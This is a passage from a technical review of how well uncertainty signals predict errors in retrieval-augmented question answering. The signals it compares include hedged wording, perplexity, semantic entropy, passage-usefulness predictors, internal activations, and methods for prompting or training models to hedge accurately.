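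A separate check gives the idea some support. Lathkar had GPT-4o answer each question three times and measured how much the answers agreed. With one added fact, agreement rose by 0.027 on the questions where the graph system had done better and by 0.003 on the others. The 0.027 increase falls just short of statistical significance.

If one correct fact makes a model overconfident, systems that retrieve in several rounds should be at risk after the first round. Lathkar tested this with IRCoT, a method that alternates between writing a reasoning step and searching for more passages. With GPT-4o writing the answers, the reversal score didn't rise as predicted. It was 0.575 at the start and 0.557, 0.566 and 0.472 after one, two and three rounds. He suggests that GPT-4o is less prone to the reversal than Claude Sonnet, but confirming this would require a test with Sonnet. The test also only loosely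 matches the original experiment, because a round of retrieval may return no useful facts.

### Labels that stay fixed while the answers change

A more basic problem is that Lathkar kept the labels from the run without added facts, so those labels don't show whether any of the new answers were right.

This matters most when three facts are added. In MuSiQue, the answer to the last link is also the answer to the whole question. For "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", the intermediate answers are Belfast and the pound sterling, so a model given both already has the final answer. The same is true of a three-hop question with three added facts. Most of the new answers should then be right and similarly worded, whatever caused the original errors. Because the old labels no longer mark errors, a score near 0.5 is expected and doesn't show that missing facts caused the confident wording.

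Fixed labels could also explain why the reversal score rises when one fact is added. Suppose the graph system did better on 100 questions and not on the other 60. Without added facts, 50% of the answers in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one sound confident. Using the formula for yes/no signals, the reversal score is (1 + 0.50 − 0.40)/2 = 0.55. Now suppose one added fact lets the model correctly answer, without hedging, 20 questions in the larger group that it had hedged on before. The share of confident answers there rises to 70%, and the score rises to (1 + 0.70 − 0.40)/2 = 0.65, although the model has made no new confident errors. To show that confident errors became more common, Lathkar would have to grade the new answers and count the confident ones that are wrong.

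The labels are based on Sonnet's answers, so they fit Llama and GPT-4o even less well. Llama had shown no reversal when the labels were based on its own answers. With plain retrieval, GPT-4o's word-overlap score on MuSiQue was 0.296 and Sonnet's was 0.083, so GPT-4o probably answered correctly some of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Its high stated confidence on those questions may have been justified.

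### Taking the passages away

Lathkar also removed the passages and had Sonnet answer the same questions from memory. The average confidence of its wording, on the full detector's scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.611 to 0.882 on questions where the graph system had done better, and from 0.522 to 0.866 on questions where the plain system had done at least as well. The passages therefore made the wording more cautious on both sets of questions, but more so on the second. The reversal score was 0.575 without passages and 0.702 with them. Lathkar concludes that memory causes the reversal and that retrieval amplifies it.

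The detector's penalty for "based on the context" may account for much of that amplification, since a model with no passages has little reason to write it. Avoiding the phrase can raise the confidence score by up to 0.20, which would be most of the change on the first group of questions. On the simpler measure, retrieval barely changed the reversal score, which was 0.594 without passages and 0.613 with them.

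The size of the effect on wording is also uncertain. When Lathkar rescored the answers from the fact experiment, average confidence with passages and no added facts was 0.803 and 0.773 for the same two groups, instead of 0.611 and 0.522. By the new scores, the passages lowered confidence by less than 0.1.

The reversal did not appear when Claude Haiku answered medical exam questions without passages. Lathkar takes this as evidence that the reversal occurs only with retrieval. That is hard to reconcile with his other experiments, in which Sonnet's wording showed a reversal without any passages and he named memory as the primary cause. The medical test also used a different model, a different type of question and a different label, which marked answers that were actually wrong. The reversal may therefore depend on comparing two retrieval systems rather than on errors.

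### Four kinds of passage and stated confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, controlled the passages more closely and graded every answer for correctness. They asked four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions from four datasets and to state their confidence as a percentage. They sorted passages into four kinds. In one example that illustrates these kinds, the question is which planet Maggie Simpson's alien father comes from, and the correct answer is Rigel VII.

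- A supporting passage gives the correct answer.
- A contradicting passage gives a specific wrong answer, such as Omicron Persei 8.
- A related passage covers the same people, relationship or theme but doesn't contain the answer.
- An irrelevant passage is about something else.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the contradicting, related and irrelevant passages. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four datasets. In the mixed conditions, the prompt had one supporting passage and two of another kind. Results for these conditions are also averaged over the three possible positions of the supporting passage.

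| Passages in the prompt | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Supporting and contradicting | 0.492 | 0.504 |
| Supporting and related | 0.142 | 0.580 |
| Supporting and irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 |
| Contradicting only | 0.777 | 0.416 |
| Related only | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.273 | 0.738 |

Adding contradicting passages raised the calibration error fivefold and left stated confidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models picked one of the competing answers, and their average confidence stayed about the same as with the supporting passage alone on the two datasets where Liu and colleagues plotted it. The calibration error was 0.525 when the supporting passage came first and 0.445 when it came last.

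Related and irrelevant passages did less harm when the prompt also contained the answer, but they raised average stated confidence. The researchers suggest that confidence rises simply because the prompt contains more text. Lathkar found that passages made wording more cautious, which is compatible with this result because Lathkar tested how having any passages affects word choice, while this experiment tested how extra passages affect a stated confidence number.

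The last three rows of the table are the most relevant to the reversal. When the prompt had only contradicting passages, stated confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This could happen if the model stated high confidence when it copied a false answer from the passages and lower confidence when it gave the correct answer from memory. Right answers were rare in this condition. If the model was overconfident throughout, a calibration error of 0.777 means that at most 22% of its answers were correct.

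With only related passages, the AUROC was 0.690, about the same as with a supporting passage, so there was no reversal. This condition is closest to Lathkar's account, in which the passages cover the right people and places but lack the needed fact. The model was still overconfident, but less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Llama's wording and stated confidence diverged sharply in one response. Given the passage naming Rigel VII and two that contradicted it, Llama answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. It began its explanation by noting that the passages provided "conflicting information", so a reader of the full response would have had a warning that the confidence figure didn't convey.

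These passages were written to fit their categories, and real search results fit them less neatly. When the four models answered with three real Wikipedia passages found by keyword search, their average calibration errors were between 0.42 and 0.52, compared with 0.54 to 0.68 without retrieval. AUROC also improved for all four. Stated confidence was therefore more accurate overall with real retrieval, but still poor.

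### Training models to judge the passages

Liu and colleagues then trained the models to take the quality of the passages into account. Each model answered questions from HotpotQA 16 times. It first judged whether each passage could answer the question and then applied three rules:

1. If the useful passages contradict one another, answer from memory.
2. Ignore irrelevant passages.
3. If no passage helps, answer from memory.

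The researchers kept responses that had judged the passages correctly and whose stated confidence was closest to the outcome. They then trained each model on about 2,000 of the responses it had produced itself.

Calibration error was 0.09 to 0.15 lower than with an ordinary prompt, depending on the model, and AUROC was 0.02 to 0.15 higher. The gains held for real passages. With a search method that matches passages by meaning, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.472 to 0.193 and its AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.812. Accuracy changed much less, rising by 1 to 2 percentage points for three models and falling by about 5 for Llama.

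Training on the answers and confidence figures but not the judgments of the passages made calibration worse for two of the models. Putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered calibration error for all four models but also lowered AUROC for three. The models' confidence fell in general without becoming better at separating correct answers from errors.

For the question about the Simpsons, the trained Llama model generated a note that the passages named three planets, used none of them and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The answer was wrong, and the correct planet was in the first passage. The rule for contradictions provides a warning but can make the model miss the right answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a contradicted passage may be correct and that the model's memory may be out of date. They didn't measure whether training also changed the hedges in the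 answers.

### Whether memory fills the missing link

Lathkar attributes the confident errors to the model filling gaps in the evidence from memory. For the question about Billy Giles, the passages might include names and a topic but not the place where he died. The model would then recall a likely place, such as Dublin, and name the euro. The answer would be fluent and specific, with no sign that the passages lacked the place of death.

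Lathkar found such gaps in about 60% of 200 HotpotQA questions on which the graph system had done better. In those cases, the plain system had passages about both ends of the chain but not the one connecting them. But in his main test, wrong answers to HotpotQA's linked questions did not sound more confident than right ones, so a missing link is not enough to cause that reversal.

Retrieved passages may also make a model surer of what it already knows. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested three larger models, including Gemma3-27B. On questions that a model could answer unaided, a relevant passage usually raised the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The passage also left the model's internal state close to its state with the question alone. Yeh and Li interpret this as the passage confirming and reinforcing the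 model's memory. These passages were relevant, so the result doesn't show that an incomplete passage has the same effect. Token probability is also a different measure from the wording of the answer.

No experiment here traces a wrong link back to memory, so that part of the explanation is an inference. Wrong links may also come from the passages, as with Gemma2-9B's answer of "Trisha Yearwood" and the false answers that Liu and colleagues' models took from contradicting passages. Yeh and Li gave Gemma3-27B questions it had answered correctly unaided, each with one distracting passage that was close in topic but didn't contain the answer. It then answered 29.7% of them incorrectly. The model evidently had the right answers in memory, so the added passages must have caused the errors.

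One way to separate the two sources would be to ask the same questions without passages and see whether the same wrong link appears. Another would be to ask about invented people and places, which the model's training data can't cover.

The answers' specific style may also have a simpler cause, Lathkar's prompt, which told the model to "Be specific and concise". That instruction encourages names and dates and leaves little room for hedges. His experiments don't separate its effect from that of memory.

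Whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer depends heavily on its training. Yeh and Li compared two versions of Gemma3-27B on questions that it couldn't answer unaided, again with one distracting passage. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave a wrong answer 72.4% of the time and declined 12.8%. The instruction-tuned version gave a wrong answer 25.1% of the time and declined 74.2%. Lathkar's account fits the base version better, but people mostly use instruction-tuned models.

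## Comparisons with other uncertainty signals

Models often word false answers as plainly as correct ones, whether the answers came from memory or from a misleading passage. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of error in token probabilities, differences between repeated answers, the retrieved passages, and the model's internal activations. In a direct comparison on answers written with retrieval, some of these signals predicted errors better than answer length did, but perplexity often did worse than length. AUROCs are comparable only within a study, because studies differ in their questions, models and definitions of error.

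### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model's words are, according to the probabilities it assigned them. It equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a perplexity of 1.1. If one of the four has a probability of 0.01 instead, perplexity rises to 3.4.

Retrieval should make perplexity more useful for predicting errors. If a question asks what currency is used where Billy Giles died, a passage that places his death in Belfast makes "pound sterling" more likely and "euro" less likely, so an unsupported answer should have higher perplexity. Perplexity can be calculated from a single answer, but this requires token probabilities, which are not available for the main closed models.

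Ansari and Agrahari tested this with four open models of up to 14 billion parameters, on questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD. Each model answered from retrieved passages. To create errors, the researchers then had the model make one change to its answer that the passages didn't support, such as a new date, a false link between two retrieved facts or a plausible extra detail. They kept an edited answer only if a language-model judge found it unsupported. After matching edited and unedited answers by length, they had 746 to 2,208 answers for each model on each dataset.

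Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. In every combination, it beat the best of three tools that compare an answer with its passages, which scored 0.68 to 0.84.

These high figures come from deliberately edited answers, which probably favour perplexity. The model generated the unedited answers, so most of their words had high probabilities. An edit replaces some of those words with ones the model didn't generate, and even a harmless rewording might raise perplexity. Also testing edits that leave the answer supported would show how much of the score depends on missing support.

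Perplexity did much worse on 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally. Its AUROC averaged 0.584 and ranged from 0.515 to 0.615 across the four models. Other models had written these answers, so perplexity may also have reflected differences in style. The average token probability did better, at 0.632. A combined score reached 0.643 by adding two other probability measures and the distance in meaning between the answer and the passages.

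### Perplexity with a single passage

Ansari and Agrahari also gave the models only the top-ranked passage and let errors arise naturally. In two settings, unsupported answers then tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones, meaning the model assigned their wording higher probability. This is the reverse of the pattern expected if high perplexity signals an error.

| Model and dataset | Passages | Unsupported answers out of 100 | AUROC of perplexity |
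|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 0.827 |

The researchers found two recurring causes of the reversal. When the passage lacked the key fact, a model could supply a plausible answer from memory and give it a high probability. In other cases, the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage didn't mention. The judge counted these refusals as unsupported, although a reader would take them as a warning. The researchers don't report how many of the errors were refusals, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from confident false answers.

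The figure for Qwen is based on only seven supported answers. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.40, and Gemma's is 0.18 to 0.40. Both intervals are below 0.5, but the researchers chose these two settings from five because they were prone to reversal. The one-passage results also seem to come from a separate run, so the second passage may not account for the whole recovery. More passages don't always help: for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, perplexity scored 0.634 with two passages and 0.620 with four.

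This tests confident errors more directly than Lathkar's three-hop result does, because the labels record whether the passages support the answer. It suggests that incomplete evidence can reverse a confidence signal even when the signal does not account for hedging words.

### Agreement between sampled answers

Perplexity, which is computed on tokens, can be higher just because the same answer can be phrased in two ways. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes token-based measures from semantic methods, which compare several answers by meaning.

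To compute semantic entropy, a system samples several answers to one question, and a second model groups those that imply each other. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If six of ten answers name Linda Davis, three name Trisha Yearwood and one names Ronnie Dunn, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten named the same singer. The usual version weights the groups by token probabilities, but Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found that simple counts gave similar results.

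Measuring semantic entropy with ten samples takes 11 runs of the language model, including one for the main answer, and 45 comparisons between answers. A probe can avoid this by estimating semantic entropy from the model's internal state. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), such estimates have a correlation of 0.82 with the sampled values, and the probes add less than a millisecond per token.

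The grouping can cause false alarms. When asked how many Oscar nominations *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* received, Gemma2-9B correctly answered eight. All ten sampled answers said eight, but some also named a category or added that the film had won one award. The second model put these answers in different groups, which gave an entropy of 1.56, higher than in the example with three different singers.

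Agreement among sampled answers can also be misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata asked Gemma2-9B which magazine with a yellow border first appeared in 1888. The answer is *National Geographic*, but all the sampled answers were *The Yellow Book*, an 1890s literary periodical that appeared in the retrieved passages. Lathkar found that sampled answers also agreed when the model drew on its memory. When he told the model to use only the passages, it sometimes repeated that it couldn't determine the answer, which also counted as agreement.

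Sampling is harder to interpret in systems that search several times, because a mistake in an early search can affect everything after it. To address this, *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) introduces R2C, which changes one step and lets the system continue from there. R2C rephrases a search query, tells the model to treat its findings so far as unhelpful, or has the model check its final answer. Confidence is the share of these altered runs that reach the original answer.

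The researchers compared 14 signals on five multi-step systems and three datasets, with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. R2C had the highest average AUROC, 0.82, and came first in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. Asking the model whether its answer is true averaged 0.77, semantic entropy averaged 0.58, and an entropy measure based on token probabilities averaged 0.49.

Counting the different meanings among the sampled answers gave 0.68, so token probabilities seem to have made semantic entropy worse. This may be because once the model has stated an answer in its reasoning, it repeats that answer with near certainty, whether or not it is right. R2C needed about three runs to match the other methods' results with ten, but each run can involve several searches. Grading required an exact match with a reference answer, so some answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently.

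### Asking the model for a rating

The p(true) score is the probability the model gives to its own main answer being true. The prompt contains the question, the passages, the main answer and several sampled alternatives. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also included 20 worked examples, which made the prompt very long.

Lathkar asked the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the retrieved passages supported answering the question. This takes one extra call and works with closed models because it doesn't need token probabilities.

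The rating had an AUROC of 0.495 and wording had one of 0.478, both close to chance. A classifier that used only features available before the answer reached 0.537. As in the main test, the label was whether the graph system did better, not whether the answer was wrong.

The rating was most useful on one-hop questions, where the passages often lacked the answer altogether. It was less useful when the missing fact linked two others. Lathkar's example is a question about the birth year of the director of the studio where an artist recorded a debut album. The passages may describe the artist and several directors without connecting them. The model would rate such passages at 0.7 to 0.9 because each one looked relevant.

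### Predicting errors from the passages

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular language model. During training, the language model answered each question from one passage at a time, and the small model learned to rank passages that led to good answers above the others. For a new question, the small model scores each of the five retrieved passages, and the highest score is used as the confidence in the answer.

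The small model does not take the answer as input, so two different answers that the language model gave from the same passages would get the same score. The method therefore predicts which questions a model will get wrong, not which of its answers to a question is wrong.

The researchers tested the method on 400 questions from each of six datasets, and a language-model judge graded the answers. The AUROCs in the table are averages over Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

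| Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | p(true) | Passage usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| WebQuestions | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| PopQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| RefuNQ | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Passage usefulness did about as well as p(true) on the first two datasets and better on the other four. Its lead was largest on RefuNQ, where some questions are about things that don't exist, such as "Who does the voice over in the Requirtion?" The researchers counted refusals as errors, so the small model could score well there by detecting that no passage fits the question. This is useful for deciding when to decline, but it is easier than detecting a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

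Declining to answer doubtful questions can make up for a smaller model's lower accuracy. Gemma2-2B was 68% accurate when it answered only the 80% of questions with the highest usefulness scores. Gemma2-27B was 65% accurate when it answered every question and 74% accurate when it also skipped 20%.

The main drawback is that the researchers had to train a separate predictor for each language model and almost every dataset, usually with tens of thousands of questions. When they trained one on SQuAD and tested it on other datasets with Gemma2-9B, its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.57 on WebQuestions, but stayed at 0.82 on TriviaQA. The scores for p(true) also fell when its worked examples came from SQuAD, including from 0.75 to 0.63 on TriviaQA.

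Whether a passage supported the answer was, on its own, a weaker predictor of correctness. When the ranking part of the training used only this signal, the average AUROC for Gemma2-9B fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

### Checking the answer against its passages

Another approach is to give the answer and its passages to a separate model trained to judge whether one text implies another. This works with closed models and takes little computation. However, the separate model tests only whether the passages support the answer, so it will accept a false answer copied from a false source. In Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's example, it could reject *The Yellow Book* because the passage gives the wrong starting date, but only if it checked the date in the question as well as the title in the answer.

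These checks can also perform poorly on specialised material. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) tested one at the bank Capital One, where customer-support agents use a retrieval system to look up internal procedures. The checker's AUROC was 0.590, or 0.634 after further training on the bank's data. A measure based on token probabilities scored 0.663.

### Reading internal activations

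The Capital One team got better predictions by using the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Token probabilities contain only part of this information. The team ran the question, passages and finished answer through Llama-3.1-8B again, collected the activations for each token of the answer and trained a small network on them to predict whether experts would accept the answer. The network's AUROC was 0.772.

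Before filtering, 90% of the system's answers were acceptable. Withholding the 14.4% of answers with the lowest confidence raised this to 94%, and withholding 29.9% raised it to 95%. The paper's figures imply that about four in five of the answers withheld at the higher rate were acceptable.

The second pass added about 0.2 seconds per answer, or 0.13 seconds when the researchers stopped it halfway through the model's layers. The method requires an open model, expert labels and retraining for each new language model. The data are private. The researchers also assumed that retrieval had worked, although the right document was missing from the first ten results for 16% of queries.

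Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used attention as an uncertainty signal. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. For each new token, they calculated ratios comparing attention to each retrieved passage with attention to the answer so far. A simple classifier trained on these ratios detected inconsistent answers with a reported success rate of up to 77%.

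The same team also tried to prevent errors by removing passages with retrieval scores below a cutoff, which they set so that about 90% of correct passages should pass. On one set of expert questions, the average consistency of the answers rose from 53.0% to 59.5%. On a set of financial questions, it fell from 65.3% to 49.7%, because the search program often failed to find the correct passage and its scores were poor indicators of which passages to keep.

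### Predicting whether retrieval helps

Some systems need to predict whether retrieval will improve an answer, which is closer to Lathkar's label than to correctness. In *RAG Performance Prediction for Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) had two models answer questions from three datasets with and without passages, and tested how well different signals predicted the change in answer quality. They report correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

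Features of the question alone were nearly useless, with most correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. The fall in the model's token-level uncertainty when it received passages was more informative, with correlations usually between 0.2 and 0.5. But these correlations depended on how the researchers measured quality. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA with one of the two search methods, the correlation was 0.385 under one measure and −0.035 under another.

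A trained model that read the question, the passages and both answers did best, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.89. A similar model that didn't see the answers reached 0.12 to 0.50. Seeing both answers helps a lot because identical answers mean that retrieval changed nothing. However, the system has to retrieve the passages and generate both answers first, so the prediction can improve the choice between them but can't save that computation.

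### What each signal requires

The AUROCs in this table come from different tests and do not rank the signals.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost per answer | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.81–0.91 on edited answers but 0.584 on human-labelled ones (Ansari and Agrahari) | Can reverse when the model has only one passage |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, usually with token probabilities | About 11 model runs, plus comparisons | Higher average than perplexity for two of three models (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata) | Repeated mistakes look certain |
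| Altered search steps | Control of the search process | Several runs with new searches | Highest average of 14 signals in multi-step systems (Soudani and colleagues) | Can miss an error that every run repeats |
| Passage rating | Ability to prompt the model | One extra call | 0.495, against 0.478 for wording (Lathkar) | Overlooks missing links between relevant passages |
| Passage usefulness | Passages and graded training questions | One small-model run per passage | Highest average for all three models (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata) | Can weaken on new kinds of question |
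| Check against passages | Answer and passages | One or more small-model runs | 0.68–0.84 for the best of three tools on edited answers (Ansari and Agrahari) | Approves false answers that a source supports |
| Internal activations | An open model and graded answers | A second pass through the model | 0.772, against 0.663 for token probabilities (Huang and colleagues) | Needs retraining for each language model |

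### Whether these signals do better than wording

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also measured answer length, which allows a direct comparison on the same answers. The figures below are averages over five datasets and exclude RefuNQ. They come from the development sets, which researchers normally use to choose a method's settings, so the score for passage usefulness may be slightly too high.

| Signal | Gemma2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
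|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| p(true) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Passage usefulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Passage usefulness and p(true) predicted errors better than answer length for all three models. Semantic entropy did only slightly better than length, and perplexity did worse for two of the three. Counting refusals as errors may again have improved the results for length, and this version of the length measure needs ten samples. In the RAGTruth test by Agnimo and colleagues, however, length outperformed every uncertainty measure for Llama-2-13B.

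The other signals' advantage over hedges is harder to establish. Lathkar's study is the only one here that scores hedging and another signal on the same retrieval-augmented answers, and both were near chance on his unusual label. One clear advantage of the other signals is that they give every answer a score, whereas most wrong answers contain no hedge.

Signals that use different information can catch different errors. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked which company the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, had targeted over unfair practices, nearly all its sampled answers named Target, but the correct answer was Lockheed. Agreement between the answers would have suggested confidence, but the passages' very low usefulness scores correctly indicated a likely error. Both signals wrongly flagged a correct answer to the question about *Close Encounters*, and both missed the error on the question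 about the magazine with the yellow border. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest combining passage usefulness with token probabilities but did not test whether this would catch more errors.

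## Prompting and training models to hedge accurately

Signals hidden from the reader, such as agreement between repeated answers, can predict errors better than a model's unprompted hedges. Researchers have therefore tried to make hedges reflect these signals. The simplest approach tells the model to hedge when it is unsure, which helps some models a lot and others hardly at all. Other approaches train the model, or estimate the chance that an answer is right and choose hedges to match. When models answered from a supplied passage, hedges chosen this way predicted errors better than prompted ones, but their AUROC was still only 0.59.

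### Telling a model to hedge

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked ten models factual questions without retrieval, first with a plain prompt and then with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. To score how confident the answers sounded, they had four models write sentences at five levels of confidence, paid people to rate the confidence of 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, and trained a small language model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same sentences.

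Readers probably disagree more than those errors suggest, because the researchers kept only ratings close to the average for each level, which left 12,762 of 50,000. They acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

The table shows AUROCs for six of the ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge | Stated confidence |
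|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The instruction raised the AUROC for all ten models, from an average of 0.56 to 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most and GPT-5 the least. GPT-5's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so the model had useful information about its errors that its wording did not reflect even with the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its stated confidence was no better than chance.

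Some of these gains may come from refusals. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence, so a model that declines more of the questions it can't answer will score higher even if the hedges in its answers are no better. Refusals could also explain why GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA with a plain prompt but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, an easier set.

### A warning about missing facts

Lathkar tried a more specific instruction with retrieval, on the 160 three-hop questions from his earlier experiments. The prompt stated how many of the needed facts it contained and told the model to express uncertainty about the rest. He measured the effect with a reversal score, which is above 0.5 when confident wording is misleading. With one correct fact added, the score was 0.538. Lathkar compares this with 0.656 without the warning and concludes that a prompt can suppress the overconfidence.

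However, the 0.656 is Claude Sonnet's score and the 0.538 is GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 0.564 without the warning, so its score fell by only 0.026 with it, less than the standard error of either score. Lathkar expects a larger effect on Sonnet but has not tested it. A working system would also rarely have a count of the missing facts.

Lathkar also asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence out of 5 after each answer. With one fact added, the ratings had a reversal score of 0.684, compared with 0.564 for the wording, and he recommends them as the better signal for choosing a search method. But the higher score means that high ratings went with labelled errors more strongly than confident wording did, so a low rating would have an AUROC of 0.316 as a warning of error. The labels again come from Sonnet's answers, though, so some of GPT-4o's high ratings may have been justified.

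### Training a model to hedge

Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being instructed to. They had the model answer each of 200 questions ten times, then assigned each question one of five confidence levels based on how much the answers differed in meaning. They paired each question with 40 sentences expressing that level of confidence, written by GPT-5 and three other models, and trained Qwen on the 8,000 pairs. After training, the model could express in one answer the uncertainty that had previously taken ten answers to measure.

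On NQ-Open, training raised the AUROC of the model's wording from 0.501 to 0.733, about the same as the 0.725 for disagreement among sampled answers. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, it rose only from 0.479 to 0.577, while the untrained model reached 0.663 when prompted to hedge. The lowest confidence level consisted of refusals, so the model may partly have learned to decline to answer.

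Other researchers have trained models to hedge accurately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which improved the calibration of hedges, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. The NOVA training did use retrieved passages, but it targeted stated confidence instead of hedges.

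### Choosing hedges to match an estimate

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers. Despite the name, the method does not retrieve evidence. It retrieves hedging phrases from a list that records how confident each phrase sounds. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the system keeps one answer from the largest group that agree in meaning.
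2. The system estimates how likely that answer is to be right. The researchers tried three estimates: how confident the answer sounds, the token probabilities, and the share of the 20 answers that agree.
3. A formula corrects the estimate, based on earlier questions with known answers.
4. The system looks up five phrases that sound about as confident as the corrected estimate.
5. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrites the answer to match those phrases.

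The correction in step 3 is a standard method called Platt scaling:

logit(corrected) = *w* × logit(raw) + *b*, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The researchers fitted *w* and *b* on the first 30% of each dataset and tested the method on the rest. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.7. If 18 of 20 answers name Linda Davis, the correction lowers the raw estimate from 0.90 to 0.60, and the rewritten answer might be "I believe it was Linda Davis." If only 12 of 20 name her, the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.38, and the answer needs a weaker phrase.

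When *w* is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't raise AUROC. The hedges can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the estimate already does.

To measure how confident a sentence sounds, three small language models each rate it three times from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore whether it is true. Their ratings correlated at 0.85 with the human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected. The prompt included some human scores from the same source, which may have raised the correlation.

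The same three models also scored the phrase list by rating each phrase when it was added to 20 sentences such as "The neighbour is home". When they later judged the rewritten answers, their ratings correlated with the intended confidence at above 0.9. That figure partly reflects the models' consistency with their own earlier ratings, and people might read the same sentences differently. Still, the list did seem to help, since the answers matched the target confidence less closely when the rewriting model received only the target and chose its own hedges.

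### Results with a passage in the prompt

One of the study's three datasets, SQuAD 2.0, supplies a passage with each question, and the prompt included that passage. This setup is close to retrieval-augmented question answering, but without a search step that could fail. The table shows averages for five open models.

| Answers on SQuAD 2.0 | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.316 | 0.498 |
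| Told to hedge | 0.311 | 0.521 |
| Rewritten to match the original wording's corrected confidence | 0.179 | 0.488 |
| Rewritten to match token probabilities | 0.156 | 0.557 |
| Rewritten to match agreement between answers | 0.131 | 0.588 |

Telling the models to hedge changed almost nothing. The retrieved passages are probably not the reason, because the instruction also had little effect on TruthfulQA, which has no passages. There it lowered gpt-oss-20b's calibration error only from 0.392 to 0.375. Tao and colleagues found a much larger drop for the same model on SimpleQA, from 0.727 to 0.542, but they used different questions and scored the wording differently.

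Rewriting lowered the calibration error by more than 40% whichever estimate it used. In the third row, the estimate came from the original wording, and both that wording and the new hedges were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The calibration error still fell because the models had been overconfident overall. They answered about 56% of the questions correctly, but their wording sounded about 84% confident. Hedging right and wrong answers alike closes most of that gap, but it doesn't help a reader identify the wrong answers.

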